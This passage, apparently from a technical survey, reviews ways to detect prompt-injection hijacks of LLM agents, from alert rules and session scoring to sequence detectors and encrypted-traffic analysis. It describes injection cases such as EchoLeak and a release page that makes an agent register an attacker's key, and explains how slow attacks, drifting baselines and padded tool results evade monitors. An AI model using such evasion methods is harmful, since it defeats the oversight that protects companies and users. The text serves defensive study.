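Security vendors publish ready-made alert rules for spikes in activity. *MCP security risks*, Mooney's guide for the monitoring company Datadog, recommends an alert when the number of tool calls to an MCP server departs from its usual level. A company can limit the rule to high-risk tools, or exclude test servers to reduce noise.

A similar rule flags bursts of errors, because a hidden prompt might make an agent repeatedly try a restricted resource. Mooney's example searches for codes 401 and 500. A company that copies the query should add 403, the usual response when an account is valid but lacks permission. The company should also measure errors as a share of calls, because ten refusals in 12 calls are more suspicious than ten in 2,000. However, an expired key can also make almost every call fail.

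*The invisible attack surface* (Raae_ and Chavarria, 2025) includes search queries for Microsoft's security products. One flags an account that sends at least 500 requests to AI services, or uses at least 20,000 tokens, at night or on weekends over a 30-day period. The reasoning is that activity at these times is more likely to come from a script than a person. But companies also run legitimate agents at night, and some use many tokens. Grok-4.5 averaged 1.12 million tokens per task in *E-Bench*, 56 times the query's threshold.

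Another query, which looks for bot-like behaviour, could rank a hijacked agent as low risk. If an account sends at least 50 requests an hour from one address and one application, and few of those requests are very large, the query labels it "Low - Likely Automation". A busy agent on a company server could fit that description whether or not an attacker controlled it. The queries count requests to AI services but not the tool calls that the agent makes afterwards.

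Mooney gives no detection or false positive rates, and neither do Raae_ and Chavarria. Their rules are a reasonable starting point for a search, but a company would have to measure how well the rules work on its own agents.

### Scoring a whole session

Banks look for fraud by combining many weak signs, such as a new device and several payments in quick succession. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns*, applied the same approach to agents. Their detector calculates a risk score after the model proposes an action and before the software carries it out. It uses 42 features in five groups:

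- **Prompt (11 features):** the length of the input and any suspicious phrases.
- **Session (8):** retries, refused actions and the variety of tools so far.
- **Tool (6):** the proposed tool and whether it fits the user's request.
- **Context (6):** outside content, sensitive files and risky actions that follow outside content.
- **Fraud (11):** new recipients or file paths, the share of high-risk calls in the last three turns, and the number of turns between a sensitive read and an outside message.

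All these features are measured in turns rather than minutes, so a slow service doesn't change the score. The model uses XGBoost, a common method that combines many small decision trees.

Yu and colleagues generated 12,000 sessions from templates and kept 2,400 for the test, half of them adversarial. There were four types of attack. In the first, the agent read a sensitive file and then e-mailed it to an outsider. In the second, it made several harmless web requests before the theft. In the third, it gradually moved to riskier tools, and in the fourth, it made a quick series of sensitive reads and then sent one message. The sessions were meant to represent both indirect injections and attacks by the user, so the results combine the two.

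| Detector | Precision | Recall | Attack sessions stopped | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 1.00 | 0.25 | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Text of the current turn | 1.00 | 0.15 | 15% | 43.0 ms |
| Text of the last three turns | 0.99 | 0.55 | 77% | 43.1 ms |
| All 42 features | 0.90 | 0.66 | 92% | 4.6 ms |

The full detector had an F1 of 0.76. Its recall understates how many sessions it stopped, because the detector checks every turn and can stop a session at any of them. A harmless opening turn counts as adversarial if the session later ends in theft, so missing that turn lowers recall even if the detector goes on to stop the theft.

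The speed is impressive, since the feature detector ran on one processor thread and the two text detectors needed a graphics card. The accuracy figures are less convincing because the templates contain the kinds of sequence that the fraud features measure, and those 11 features alone reached an F1 of 0.76. In a separate comparison, removing the context features, which Yu and colleagues consider especially important for indirect attacks, raised the F1 from 0.81 to 0.82. The test therefore gives little evidence that the detector recognises injected content.

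### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents make a million calls a day, ten of them hijacked, and a detector has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.8%.

- It catches 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 hijacked calls on an average day.
- It flags 0.008 × 999,990 = about 8,000 harmless calls.
- Its precision is 9.9 ÷ 8,010, or about 0.12%.

If each alert took an analyst five minutes, the company would need more than 80 full-time analysts. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half of the alerts to be real.

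Most published tests don't show this problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed 11 evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. In the evaluations that mixed harmless and bad cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. None of the 11 evaluations varied that share.

They then trained detectors on AgentDrift, the synthetic trajectories described earlier, and calculated their precision at lower attack rates. One detector used counts of each tool and features such as the number of calls, repeated calls and the length of results. Its AUROC was 0.879, but with 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. With 0.1% hijacked, its precision was 0.4%.

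Precision also depended on the type of harmless sessions included. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of those designed to look suspicious. At the 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were suspicious-looking.

### Ways to reduce false alarms

Scoring sessions instead of calls reduces the number of decisions. If each session has 20 calls, a million calls make 50,000 sessions. If the ten hijacked calls are in ten different sessions and the error rates stay the same, the detector raises 400 false alarms and its precision is 2.4%. This is 20 times better than scoring individual calls, but the error rates may change. A system that flags a session whenever any call looks suspicious has 20 chances to raise a false alarm on each harmless session. If those chances were independent, it would flag about 15%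 of harmless sessions, or 7,400 a day. The detector has to score the session as a whole, as the one from Yu and colleagues does.

A company could also require two signals before raising an alert. Mooney suggests combining a surge in tool calls with unusual inputs to those tools. Suppose the second signal has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 1%. If its errors are independent of the first signal's, daily false alarms fall from 8,000 to 80 and precision rises to 10%.

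False alarms from different signals are often related, however. An agent with an expired key may retry every request, which raises both its call count and its error count. If the second signal also went off for half of the original false alarms, 4,000 would remain and the precision would be only 0.22%. A company should therefore check how often two signals go off together in normal work before relying on the combination.

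Traps provide a signal that has little connection to activity levels. *AgentShield* (2026) places fake tools and fake credentials among an agent's real ones. No legitimate task needs them, so their use is strong evidence that something is wrong. But an attacker's instructions may never lead the agent to a trap. AgentShield detected 25.8% to 36.5% of all attempted injections, a total that includes those the models refused. Requiring a triggered trap for every alert would miss many attacks, so a trap is more useful as a separate alarm.

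A weak signal can instead start a further check. Dubey measured Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, as a judge of agents' work. It caught 54.8% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy cases. At the same rates, it would pass on about 416 false alarms and five real attacks from the 8,010 daily alerts, for a precision of 1.3%, and miss nearly half of the attacks that the first detector caught. A stronger judge could do better, but a company needs to measure this. In an earlier simulation that assumed a judge with 90% recall, Dubey estimated that this kind of escalation would keep 82% of the detections that judging every step would produce. With the measured rates, the estimate fell to 43%.

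### Choosing a limit and a response

One way to set an alert threshold is to start with the number of alerts that people can investigate. If a company handles a million calls a day and has time to investigate 50 false alarms a day, it can accept a false positive rate of 0.005%. It then sets the threshold so that only one in 20,000 harmless calls scores higher. Estimating that threshold requires a record of far more than 20,000 harmless calls. The company then runs test injections to measure how many attacks the detector still catches.

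The alert threshold needs rechecking whenever the agents' work changes. Abbasi and colleagues tested their count-based detector on types of work it had not trained on, such as e-mail or coding, where all the tools were new to it. It flagged between 50% and 72% of harmless sessions. Resetting the threshold with 200 unlabelled sessions from the new work reduced the average false-alarm rate to between 22% and 31%, which is still too high for alerts that a person has to read.

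The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alert. Suppose a successful theft costs $10,000, an automatic check costs 10 cents, and wrongly blocking a task costs $50. At a precision of 0.12%, the expected loss from ignoring an alert is about $12, so it makes sense to run the check but not to block the task straight away.

Yu and colleagues use two limits for this reason. Below the lower limit, the agent continues. Between the two, the system can turn off powerful tools, ask for confirmation or send the action for a closer check. Above the upper limit, it blocks and records the action. In the middle range, a mail assistant could keep reading and drafting while the system holds any outside message until a check is complete.

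*SafeDream* (2026) applies a similar middle range to CUSUM. It adds up risk over the turns of a conversation and runs a further analysis when the sum is near the alarm level. It targets users who gradually talk a model into breaking its rules, so it would need a separate test on agents affected by prompt injection.

### Slow attacks and single requests

An attacker who knows that a company watches for spikes can spread the extra calls out over time. If the attacker adds 2.5 calls a minute to the agent that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 5, the textbook CUSUM takes 38 minutes on average to raise an alarm. By then the agent has made 95 extra calls. If the attacker adds one call every ten minutes, the alarm rate barely changes, and the agent could copy 48 files in an eight-hour day.

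If a company keeps updating its baseline, a slow enough attack becomes part of it. If activity rises by 5% a week and the company resets the baseline each week, calls could more than triple in half a year without ever rising far above the baseline. Comparing current counts with an older, fixed period would reveal the rise, but it would also show a lot of legitimate growth that someone would have to explain. In Dubey's tests, every monitor that looked for surprising steps missed gradual changes of goal, while the main monitor caught 66% to 86% of abrupt changes in four of the five sets of runs that included them.

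Attackers can also change some of the measurements directly. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the injected tool result in each attacked session. Their count-based detector had learned from the synthetic data that hijacked sessions have short results, and its recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They changed only the records, so the test does not show whether a real agent would still follow the longer injection.

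Some attacks need only one request. EchoLeak, for example, hid a secret in the address of an image. In the CUSUM example, one extra call raises the agent's count from 10 to 11 calls per minute, but the sum grows only when the count exceeds 12.5. Lowering that limit would not help much, because the agent often makes 11 calls in a normal minute. Counting new destinations could catch a single request to an unfamiliar site, but it would have missed EchoLeak, which used a familiar Microsoft domain.

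## Detecting injection from the order of tool calls

One extra call barely changes an agent's totals, but it may come at an unusual point in the task. The assistant that answers suppliers might read files all day but almost never upload one to an outside site right after reading it. A detector that has learned the usual order of calls can look for departures from it in the agent log.

### Scoring each transition

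The simplest version looks at pairs of consecutive calls. For every call a in the normal logs, it counts how often each possible call b came next. Dividing by the number of times anything followed a gives P(b given a), the estimated probability of b after a. The score of a step is then:

score = −ln P(b given a)

A transition that always happens scores 0, and each tenfold drop in probability adds 2.3. The probabilities below are invented for the supplier assistant.

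| Call a | Next call b | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an e-mail | Look up the supplier | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Look up the supplier | Save a draft | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Read an e-mail | List the files | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| List the files | Search the files | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Search the files | Read a file | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Read a file | Read another file | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Read a file | Upload to an outside site | 0.001 | 6.9 |
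| Upload to an outside site | Save a draft | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The normal run contains only the first two transitions, so its highest score is 0.5. In the hijacked run, the upload scores 6.9.

The detector still has to combine these step scores into one score for the run. Their sum is 0.9 for the normal run and 21.3 for the hijacked one, but 9.0 of the 21.3 comes from reading one file after another, which is ordinary work. A long harmless task could reach the same total. The average for the hijacked run is only 1.2, because the upload is averaged with 17 other transitions. Using the highest single score keeps the upload visible, but a long run has more chances to include something rare.

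A transition that never occurred in the logs would have a probability of zero and an infinite score. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the reliability of agents, avoids this by adding one to every count. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 file reads, none followed immediately by an upload. With seven tools and two ways for a run to end (success or failure), the estimated probability of an upload after a file read is 1 ÷ 1,009, which gives a score of 6.9. With only ten file reads, the probability would be 1 ÷ 19 and the score 2.9. A transition that has never occurred before can therefore get a fairly ordinary score if it follows a tool the agent rarely uses.

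The last two calls may predict the next one better than the last call alone, but a model that uses both needs far more data. With 40 tools, the number of possible transitions rises from 1,600 to 64,000, and most would have few or no examples.

New tools also cause trouble for more complex models. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors, including a neural network that takes the sequence of tool names as input. During testing, they hid the names of more and more tools. Once fewer than about half of the calls used a familiar tool, the ranking of the detectors reversed. Also hiding a fifth of the names during training removed the reversal for the neural network.

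### Hijacks made of ordinary transitions

If employees often ask the assistant to send suppliers their contracts, every call in that task gets a low score. An injected instruction to send a contract to a competitor produces the same calls with a different recipient, and the transition model ignores recipients.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks that need extra tools from attacks that only change the inputs to tools the task already uses. If an injection makes an assistant send money while it is summarising e-mails, the payment is an extra call. If the task is to summarise a document and publish the result, an injection can make the assistant publish the attacker's text without adding any call. Transition scores have a reasonable chance of catching the payment but almost no chance of catching the attacker's text.

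A developer could include some of the inputs in the model, for example by treating "send to a known contact" and "send to a new address" as different calls. This would help with the contract, but each split leaves fewer examples of each transition, and the developer has to guess which inputs will matter.

Even a complete record of a call may not show what caused it. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that sending an e-mail may continue the user's request or may depend on an instruction in a retrieved document. To find the cause, AttriGuard and AgentSentry weaken or remove the instructions in outside content and have the agent choose its next call again. If the agent no longer makes the call, that content probably caused it. AgentSentry stopped every attack in its main tests, with false positive rates of 2.1% to 5.2%. This method requires control of the running agent,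 whereas the detectors below work from a record of its steps.

### TraceAegis: rules from normal runs

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, extract rules from an agent's normal runs, using both the order of the calls and their content. Their main example is an agent for a clinic. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, asks a tool which departments suit the patient, and then gets a checklist from each department. The method has four steps:

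1. An algorithm assigns each tool to a level according to its place in normal runs. Orthopaedics and psychiatry share a level because the agent may contact them in either order.
2. A second algorithm splits each run into short paths with one branch each, such as keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics.
3. A language model summarises the inputs and results of similar paths as a condition, such as "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".
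4. TraceAegis checks whether each path in a new run appeared in the normal runs. If it did, a language model checks the conditions.

The path check would flag a run in which the agent requested a checklist before looking up any symptoms. The condition check would flag a run that sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even though the order of calls was normal.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests for a car maker. For each agent, they made 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had a new order of calls, caused by either a malicious tool result or an improper request from the user, so only some of that half involved prompt injection. The other half kept a familiar order but contained a wrong match, such as pairing back pain with psychiatry.

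With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis had an F1 of 0.97 for the clinic and 0.93 for purchasing. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.85 and 0.84 when it judged the runs without the rules. The published figures imply that TraceAegis flagged about 3% of normal clinic runs and 7% of normal purchasing runs. With Gemma 3 27B, a weaker model, TraceAegis's F1 fell to 0.81 and 0.74.

The order rules worked very well in purchasing, where TraceAegis caught all 150 runs that called tools in a new order, with each of five language models. It caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 runs that called them in a familiar order.

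The most realistic test took place at a technology company whose agent searches software for vulnerabilities and normally checks the running code before writing a report. In one attack, hidden content in a configuration file made the agent write the report first. In another, the agent ran a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 altered runs (94%), but Liu and colleagues give no false positive rate for this test.

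The method suits all three agents because they follow largely fixed workflows. A general assistant with different tasks every day would keep producing harmless call sequences that the rules don't permit. The training logs also have to be free of attacks. New runs can add permitted relationships between tools but never remove them, so an undetected hijack in the logs could add its order of calls to the rules.

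### Trajectory Guard: matching a plan to its task

Unlike TraceAegis, *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) needs the user's request, which it compares with the agent's steps. It can do this before the agent carries them out. The detector converts the request and each step into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. One part of the model learns to place a request close to a plan that suits it. Another part compresses the sequence of steps and reconstructs it, which is easier for familiar sequences. The detector treats a plan as abnormal if it is far from the request or hard to reconstruct.

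Advani trained Trajectory Guard on 5,752 normal plans for work such as banking and telephone support. He used GPT-5 to create abnormal plans by inserting one to three wrong steps into plans held out of training. In one telephone-support task, GPT-5 added a search for new apps to download. Trajectory Guard had an F1 of 0.88 on one collection of plans and 0.94 on another. Methods that averaged the steps without regard to order reached 0.69 at best. Matching plans to tasks alone gave an F1 of 0.82, rebuilding the sequence alone gave 0.75, and combining the two gave 0.92.

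These tests measure planning mistakes, not injections. An attacker would have good reason to choose a step that fits the task better than an app search.

Trajectory Guard also caught 86% of 3,802 attacks from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failures from a collection of multi-agent logs. The RAS-Eval attacks are broader than prompt injection. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, reports that 82% of them changed both the inputs to a tool and its results. Neither collection included normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. On the two sets of plans that included normal examples, Trajectory Guard's precision and recall imply false positive rates of roughly 5% and 10%.

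The main advantage is speed. A check took 32 milliseconds on a graphics card, while the language models that Advani tested as judges took more than half a second. But the F1 score falls from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of 11 or more, because the model compresses every plan into 128 numbers, regardless of its length.

### DriftNet: a label for every step

DriftNet, the detector that Pinjari and Saint-Germain published in September 2026, estimates the probability that an injection hijacked the run. It also gives each step one of the four AgentDrift labels (benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection), so that an investigator who gets an alert can find the content that caused the hijack and the actions to undo.

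For each step, DriftNet combines the tool's name, the agent's stated reasoning, the inputs and the result into one text, which an existing language model turns into 768 numbers. DriftNet adds four "world" features, which compare the inputs with a list of the user's own contacts and organisations. Three record whether the inputs contain an e-mail address, an external e-mail address or an external web address. The fourth is a numerical measure of the external e-mail addresses.

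In the earlier loan example, all four features are zero at the fee lookup because the agent has not yet used the attacker's address. The first three rise above zero when the agent registers the address as a payee. They show only whether the user knows the recipient, not who the recipient is.

A small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then processes the steps together. It can use later steps to label earlier ones, which helps when an agent reads an injection and acts on it several calls later. The part that Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained has fewer than two million parameters.

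Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained DriftNet on 9,081 of AgentDrift's 12,536 trajectories and used 1,722 for the final test. No task template appeared in both groups. DriftNet caught 763 of 775 attacks and raised 14 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.983. It found the exact entry point in 98.7% of attacks. The table compares it with the simple classifier based on totals, which they retrained on the same data.

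| Type of run | Flagged by the simple classifier | Flagged by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed execution | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Resisted injection (218 runs) | 17.0% | 0% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking (204 runs) | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary harmless run | 9.0% | 1.5% |

Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute the improvement to reading the steps as a sequence. But the simple classifier lacked most of the steps' text as well as their order. A fairer test of order would give another detector the same text with the steps shuffled.

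The errors were few enough to read individually. Eleven of the 12 missed attacks were partial or delayed hijacks. In 11 of the 12, the agent did something with no outside recipient, such as freezing a card or moving an e-mail to a folder. In nine, the supposed injection point contained no readable instruction, which suggests a fault in the synthetic data. Most of the false alarms came from coding and web tasks, in which agents often open outside sites or run commands that resemble an attacker's.

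Moving the alert threshold would correct very few of the errors, because the model made nearly all of them with high confidence. Eleven of the missed attacks had a predicted probability of attack below 12%, and 12 of the 14 false alarms had one above 99%.

### Why DriftNet's score may not carry over

Llama 3.3 70B wrote all of the AgentDrift trajectories, so a detector might learn that model's habits. It might also rely on the invented "world" that comes with each trajectory, which includes a user, a company and contacts. Trajectories that share a world tend to belong to the same category, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that a lookup table could classify 86.1% of trajectories correctly from the identity of the world alone.

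DriftNet's four world features do not reveal this identity, but the text of each step contains names and addresses that might. The lookup could account for part of the overall F1, but it can't explain how DriftNet finds the exact entry point within a run or why it flagged no resisted injections.

Abbasi and colleagues ran a harder test. They rebuilt the DriftNet architecture from its description, because the code and trained model were not public, and trained it and several other detectors on AgentDrift. They then tested the detectors on recordings of 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 normal ones from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which real language models carry out simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52.

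The rebuilt version did not use the agent's stated reasoning, so the original might do better. But a near-perfect score on AgentDrift is weak evidence that a detector would work on a company's own agents without retraining.

A general language model handled the change better. AlignmentCheck, part of a security toolkit called LlamaFirewall, uses such a model to check whether the agent's latest call pursues a goal the user did not set. It had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark. But if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 9.6% of its alerts would be correct when it ran on Llama 3.3 70B with its standard decision rule.

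### AgentTracer: working back from one suspicious call

Sometimes an investigation starts with a single bad action, such as a deleted file, and investigators must work out what led to it. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to download a software release and upload it to a GitHub repository. An instruction on the release page makes the agent register the attacker's access key, read some e-mail, verify the GitHub account and clear its working memory. The agent does these things between steps of the real task. If an investigator notices only the cleared memory, the most urgent thing to find is the access key, because the company needs to revoke it.

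Following the order of the calls would mix the two tasks together, and the malicious calls may not pass any data to one another. AgentTracer instead uses the agent's written reasoning to work out which information led to each call:

1. It finds the suspicious call in the log and goes back to the user request that preceded it.
2. A language model extracts the reasons for each call between the two. AgentTracer uses them to link the call to an earlier result or to the user's request.
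3. It builds a description of what the request allows, including necessary supporting steps. Sending a report, for example, may require finding and reading it first.
4. It marks any call with an unauthorised action, an unauthorised target or a broken condition, such as the wrong payment amount.
5. It follows the marked calls backwards from the suspicious one. If the trail ends at outside content, AgentTracer reports an injection and its entry point. Otherwise, it does not blame an injection.

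To test AgentTracer, Yao and colleagues placed 600 logs of successful attacks from two benchmarks among 9,000 harmless tool calls from five months of use. AgentTracer identified 97% of the attacks as injections and found the exact entry point in 94%. On average, it recovered 90% of the malicious calls in each attack, and 94% of the calls it reported were malicious.

In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the entry point in 94%, compared with 76% for the best existing tracing method and 70% for the coding agent Codex when it searched the logs directly. Relying on order alone made AgentTracer less accurate. When Yao and colleagues replaced the links based on reasoning with links between consecutive calls, entry-point accuracy fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of malicious calls recovered fell from 90% to 59%.

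These results are for cases where somebody has already found a suspicious call. Yao and colleagues also checked individual links in 100 runs without injections, and AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate links (3.5%). In another 25 links, the agent departed from the user's request without any attacker. The researchers did not run the full backward trace on these logs, so it is unclear how often AgentTracer would attribute a harmless call to an injection if that call had raised an alert.

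### What the records have to contain

| Method | Information it uses |
|---|---|
| Transition scores | Tool names in order |
| TraceAegis | Tool names, inputs and results in order |
| Trajectory Guard | The user's task and the planned steps |
| DriftNet | Tool names, inputs, results, stated reasoning and the user's contacts |
| AgentTracer | The user's request, tool names, inputs, results and stated reasoning |

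A network flow record doesn't contain tool names, inputs, results or the model's reasoning. A gateway that logs complete MCP messages can supply the first three, and Liu and colleagues collected their data this way. The reasoning has to come from the agent software, if the model provides it. That reasoning may be a poor account of why the model made a call, so AgentTracer uses a stated reason only when it can match the reason to a call that the agent carried out.

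Zavrak used RAS-Eval to test how much the text of tool inputs and results helps a detector. A version that used only the tool's name, a number derived from the inputs, and the length of the result had an AUROC of 0.64 on new tasks. A version that used the text reached 0.89. When training and test runs shared the same tasks, the first version appeared to reach 0.90, largely because it could recognise which tools went with which task.

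The best detector in the study, a set of decision trees, scored 0.975. It received only a summary of the text across all the calls, so it ignored their order. At least on this benchmark, the content of the calls was more useful than their order. However, the normal runs came from eight language models and the attacks from only one, so some of the score may reflect differences between models.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

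Most tests use a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker can study a defence and keep changing the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported attack success rates near zero.

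He et al. found a similar weakness in defences for agents. Methods that did well against fixed attacks let through between 29.5% and 82.0% of adaptive attacks. AttriGuard let through 6.6% when the agent used Gemini 2.5. The simulated attackers knew exactly how the defence worked and could try many times, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to what a company should expect from an ordinary criminal.

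There are no comparable results for TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard, DriftNet or AgentTracer. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed 11 evaluations, including those of the first three, and only the evaluation of a detector called Praetor included adaptive attackers. AgentTracer's main tests used attacks from existing benchmarks, and these attacks were not designed to evade it.

A detector that examines an agent's actions may be harder to evade than a text filter, because the attacker still has to make the agent do something harmful. But most of the attacks that DriftNet missed involved no outside recipient, and nobody had designed them to avoid detection.

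## What encrypted traffic shows about an agent's behaviour

The sequence detectors all need to read an agent's steps, either in its own log or at a gateway, but a company may have neither. An employee can install a coding agent that the security team doesn't know about, and an attacker who controls a machine can alter its logs. The agent's traffic may still cross the company's network, although TLS, the standard encryption for web connections, hides the content.

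### What encryption leaves visible

An observer between an agent and the services it uses, such as a company firewall or an internet provider, can still record:

- the size of each packet, the small unit in which networks carry data
- its direction, towards the agent or away from it
- its time of arrival
- bursts, which are runs of packets in one direction, and the pauses between them
- the destination's IP address and usually its domain name

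The observer cannot read the prompt, the tool's name, the text of a web page or the full web address. The domain name appears in the DNS lookup and at the start of the TLS connection, where the agent's software sends it to identify the server. Encrypted Client Hello, a standard from March 2026, hides the domain name in the TLS connection, but Vectra AI's *Encrypted traffic analysis* cites a 2025 measurement in which only 0.06% of connections used it.

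However, the destination of a connection doesn't always show whether an agent is calling a model. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) notes that AI providers often share a delivery network with unrelated services, and that an agent can reach a model through a relay with an innocuous name. A network sensor also can't identify which program on a laptop opened a connection. If the model runs on the laptop itself, the sensor has no model calls to record.

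### The rhythm of the agent loop

The earlier logs of the supplier assistant left out its requests to the language model. The invented table below includes them, as a sensor on the company's network might record them during a normal run.

| Time | Destination | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:00 | Model provider | 24 KB | 1 KB |
| 09:14:02 | Mail service | 1 KB | 38 KB |
| 09:14:03 | Model provider | 62 KB | 1 KB |
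| 09:14:06 | Supplier database | 1 KB | 3 KB |
| 09:14:07 | Model provider | 65 KB | 5 KB |
| 09:14:11 | Mail service | 4 KB | 1 KB |
| 09:14:12 | Model provider | 70 KB | 1 KB |

Model calls alternate with tool calls. The uploads to the model provider grow because each one repeats the earlier text and adds the latest result. The second upload is 38 KB larger than the first, which is the size of the e-mail. An observer who saw only the connection to the model provider could therefore estimate how much data each tool returned. (Some providers store the earlier text, so the software sends only the new part.)

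In the hijacked run, the sensor would also record the 2,390 KB upload to docs-review.example, but it would not record that the files were contracts or that the employee had asked only for a draft reply.

The rhythm of the traffic also depends on whether the agent or the model provider carries out a tool call. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways Claude Code gets information from the web. For a search, Claude Code relies on the model provider, so most of the traffic is between the agent and the provider. To read a specific page, it contacts the site directly, which adds a DNS lookup and a download.

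This difference affects how investigators trace the source of an injection. If the provider ran the search, the injected text may have arrived inside the provider's encrypted reply. In that case, the company's network would never have contacted the attacker's site, so its DNS logs would not contain the site's name.

### Recognising agents and their tasks

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines the traffic between a user and a cloud-based agent. Its system, AgentPrint, counts the packets and bytes in each short slice of time, and a neural network learns which patterns go with which activity. A web search produced one burst when the agent retrieved papers and another when it summarised them. Image generation began with a text description, followed by a wait and then a large burst. Traffic from ordinary conversation was much more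 even.

AgentPrint distinguished five types of behaviour with an average F1 of 0.924. It averaged an F1 of 0.866 at identifying which of 50 agents a user had contacted when every test recording came from an agent it had trained on. The median F1 stayed above 0.80 when the test also included agents it had not trained on.

The researchers designed the prompts to trigger each agent's special functions, which made the agents easier to tell apart. They did this because an e-mail-writing agent may answer a casual health question like any other chatbot. People ask agents many such questions, so AgentPrint would probably do worse in everyday use.

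In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which of ten kinds of task a team of two to five agents was working on, such as bargaining, bug fixing or contract analysis. The simulated observer could see the size, direction and timing of packets between the agents and their language model, but no addresses and no messages between agents.

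The paper's abstract reports 2,838 of these team runs, but the description of the method reports 4,070 successful runs, of which 3,970 had usable recordings. The abstract also reports accuracy of up to 90.7%, while the highest figures in the detailed results are about 86%.

| Traffic features used | Agents contact one another directly | A central planner coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| All features, all agents | 85.3% | 86.0% |
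| All features, one agent | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Workflow features only, all agents | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| Random guess | 10% | 10% |

The workflow features describe the timing of packets, the pauses and the changes of direction. They exclude every measure of packet size and data volume, so making every packet the same size would not be enough to hide the task.

The classifier's accuracy also depended on how the teams of agents were organised. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained it on one form of coordination and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. A company that reorganised its agents would have to retrain the classifier.

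The set-up was simpler than a real cloud service. In the team runs, all the agents used the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the researchers' own server. The researchers recorded the traffic inside that machine, so the recordings lack the delays and lost packets of the open internet.

A company could try to detect injections with such a classifier by comparing the task it assigned with the task the traffic resembles. At 86% accuracy, though, about 14% of harmless runs would look like the wrong task, which would mean about 1,400 false alarms a day at 10,000 daily runs. The comparison could also miss many attacks, since a contract review with two hijacked calls may still look like a contract review.

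### Activity within a run

Li and colleagues ran agents on machines they controlled and recorded the agents' logs and all their traffic. The resulting data set, ANT, contains 3,114 runs of 20 tasks. It covers five combinations of agent software and model, such as Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. The tasks fall into five scenarios: code and data work, general questions, scientific evidence, operating applications, and cybersecurity misuse.

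They tested 13 existing methods. Five came from research on classifying encrypted traffic, and eight came from website fingerprinting, the practice of working out which site someone is visiting over an encrypted connection. They hid the IP addresses so that the methods could not memorise destinations.

The best method identified the correct scenario in 72.7% of test runs and the worst in 43.1%. Always answering "general questions" would have been correct in 34.4%. The methods often confused general questions with scientific evidence, because in both scenarios the agent searches, reads and writes an answer.

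The connection to the model provider was especially informative. When Li and colleagues retrained the eight website-fingerprinting methods on that traffic alone, the methods' accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points. Excluding that traffic lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. A monitor that ignores the model provider because it is a familiar destination would miss some of the most informative traffic.

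Individual steps were harder to identify. Li and colleagues sorted them into 47 groups, such as searching, reading a file or running a command. The eight methods identified 35.5% to 46.2% of steps correctly, compared with 25% for always answering "search". The researchers also made the task easier by using the agents' logs to mark where each step began. An observer with only the network traffic would have to find those boundaries first.

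### ANT's test for malicious runs

ANT also tests whether a method can separate malicious runs from harmless ones. The test set has 209 runs, 20 of them malicious. In those 20, the agent wrote code for cyberattacks, tried to escape from a restricted programming environment, or attacked a deliberately vulnerable website.

All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate, but that is very easy to achieve on this data because 189 of the 209 runs were harmless. A detector that never raised an alert would be 90.4% accurate, yet it would miss all 20 malicious runs and so have a recall of zero.

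The table gives the counts implied by the published rates for seven of the methods.

| Method | Malicious runs caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 189) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alert | 0 | 0 | 90.4% |
| AWF | 3 | 3 | 90.4% |
| FlowLens | 4 | 0 | 92.3% |
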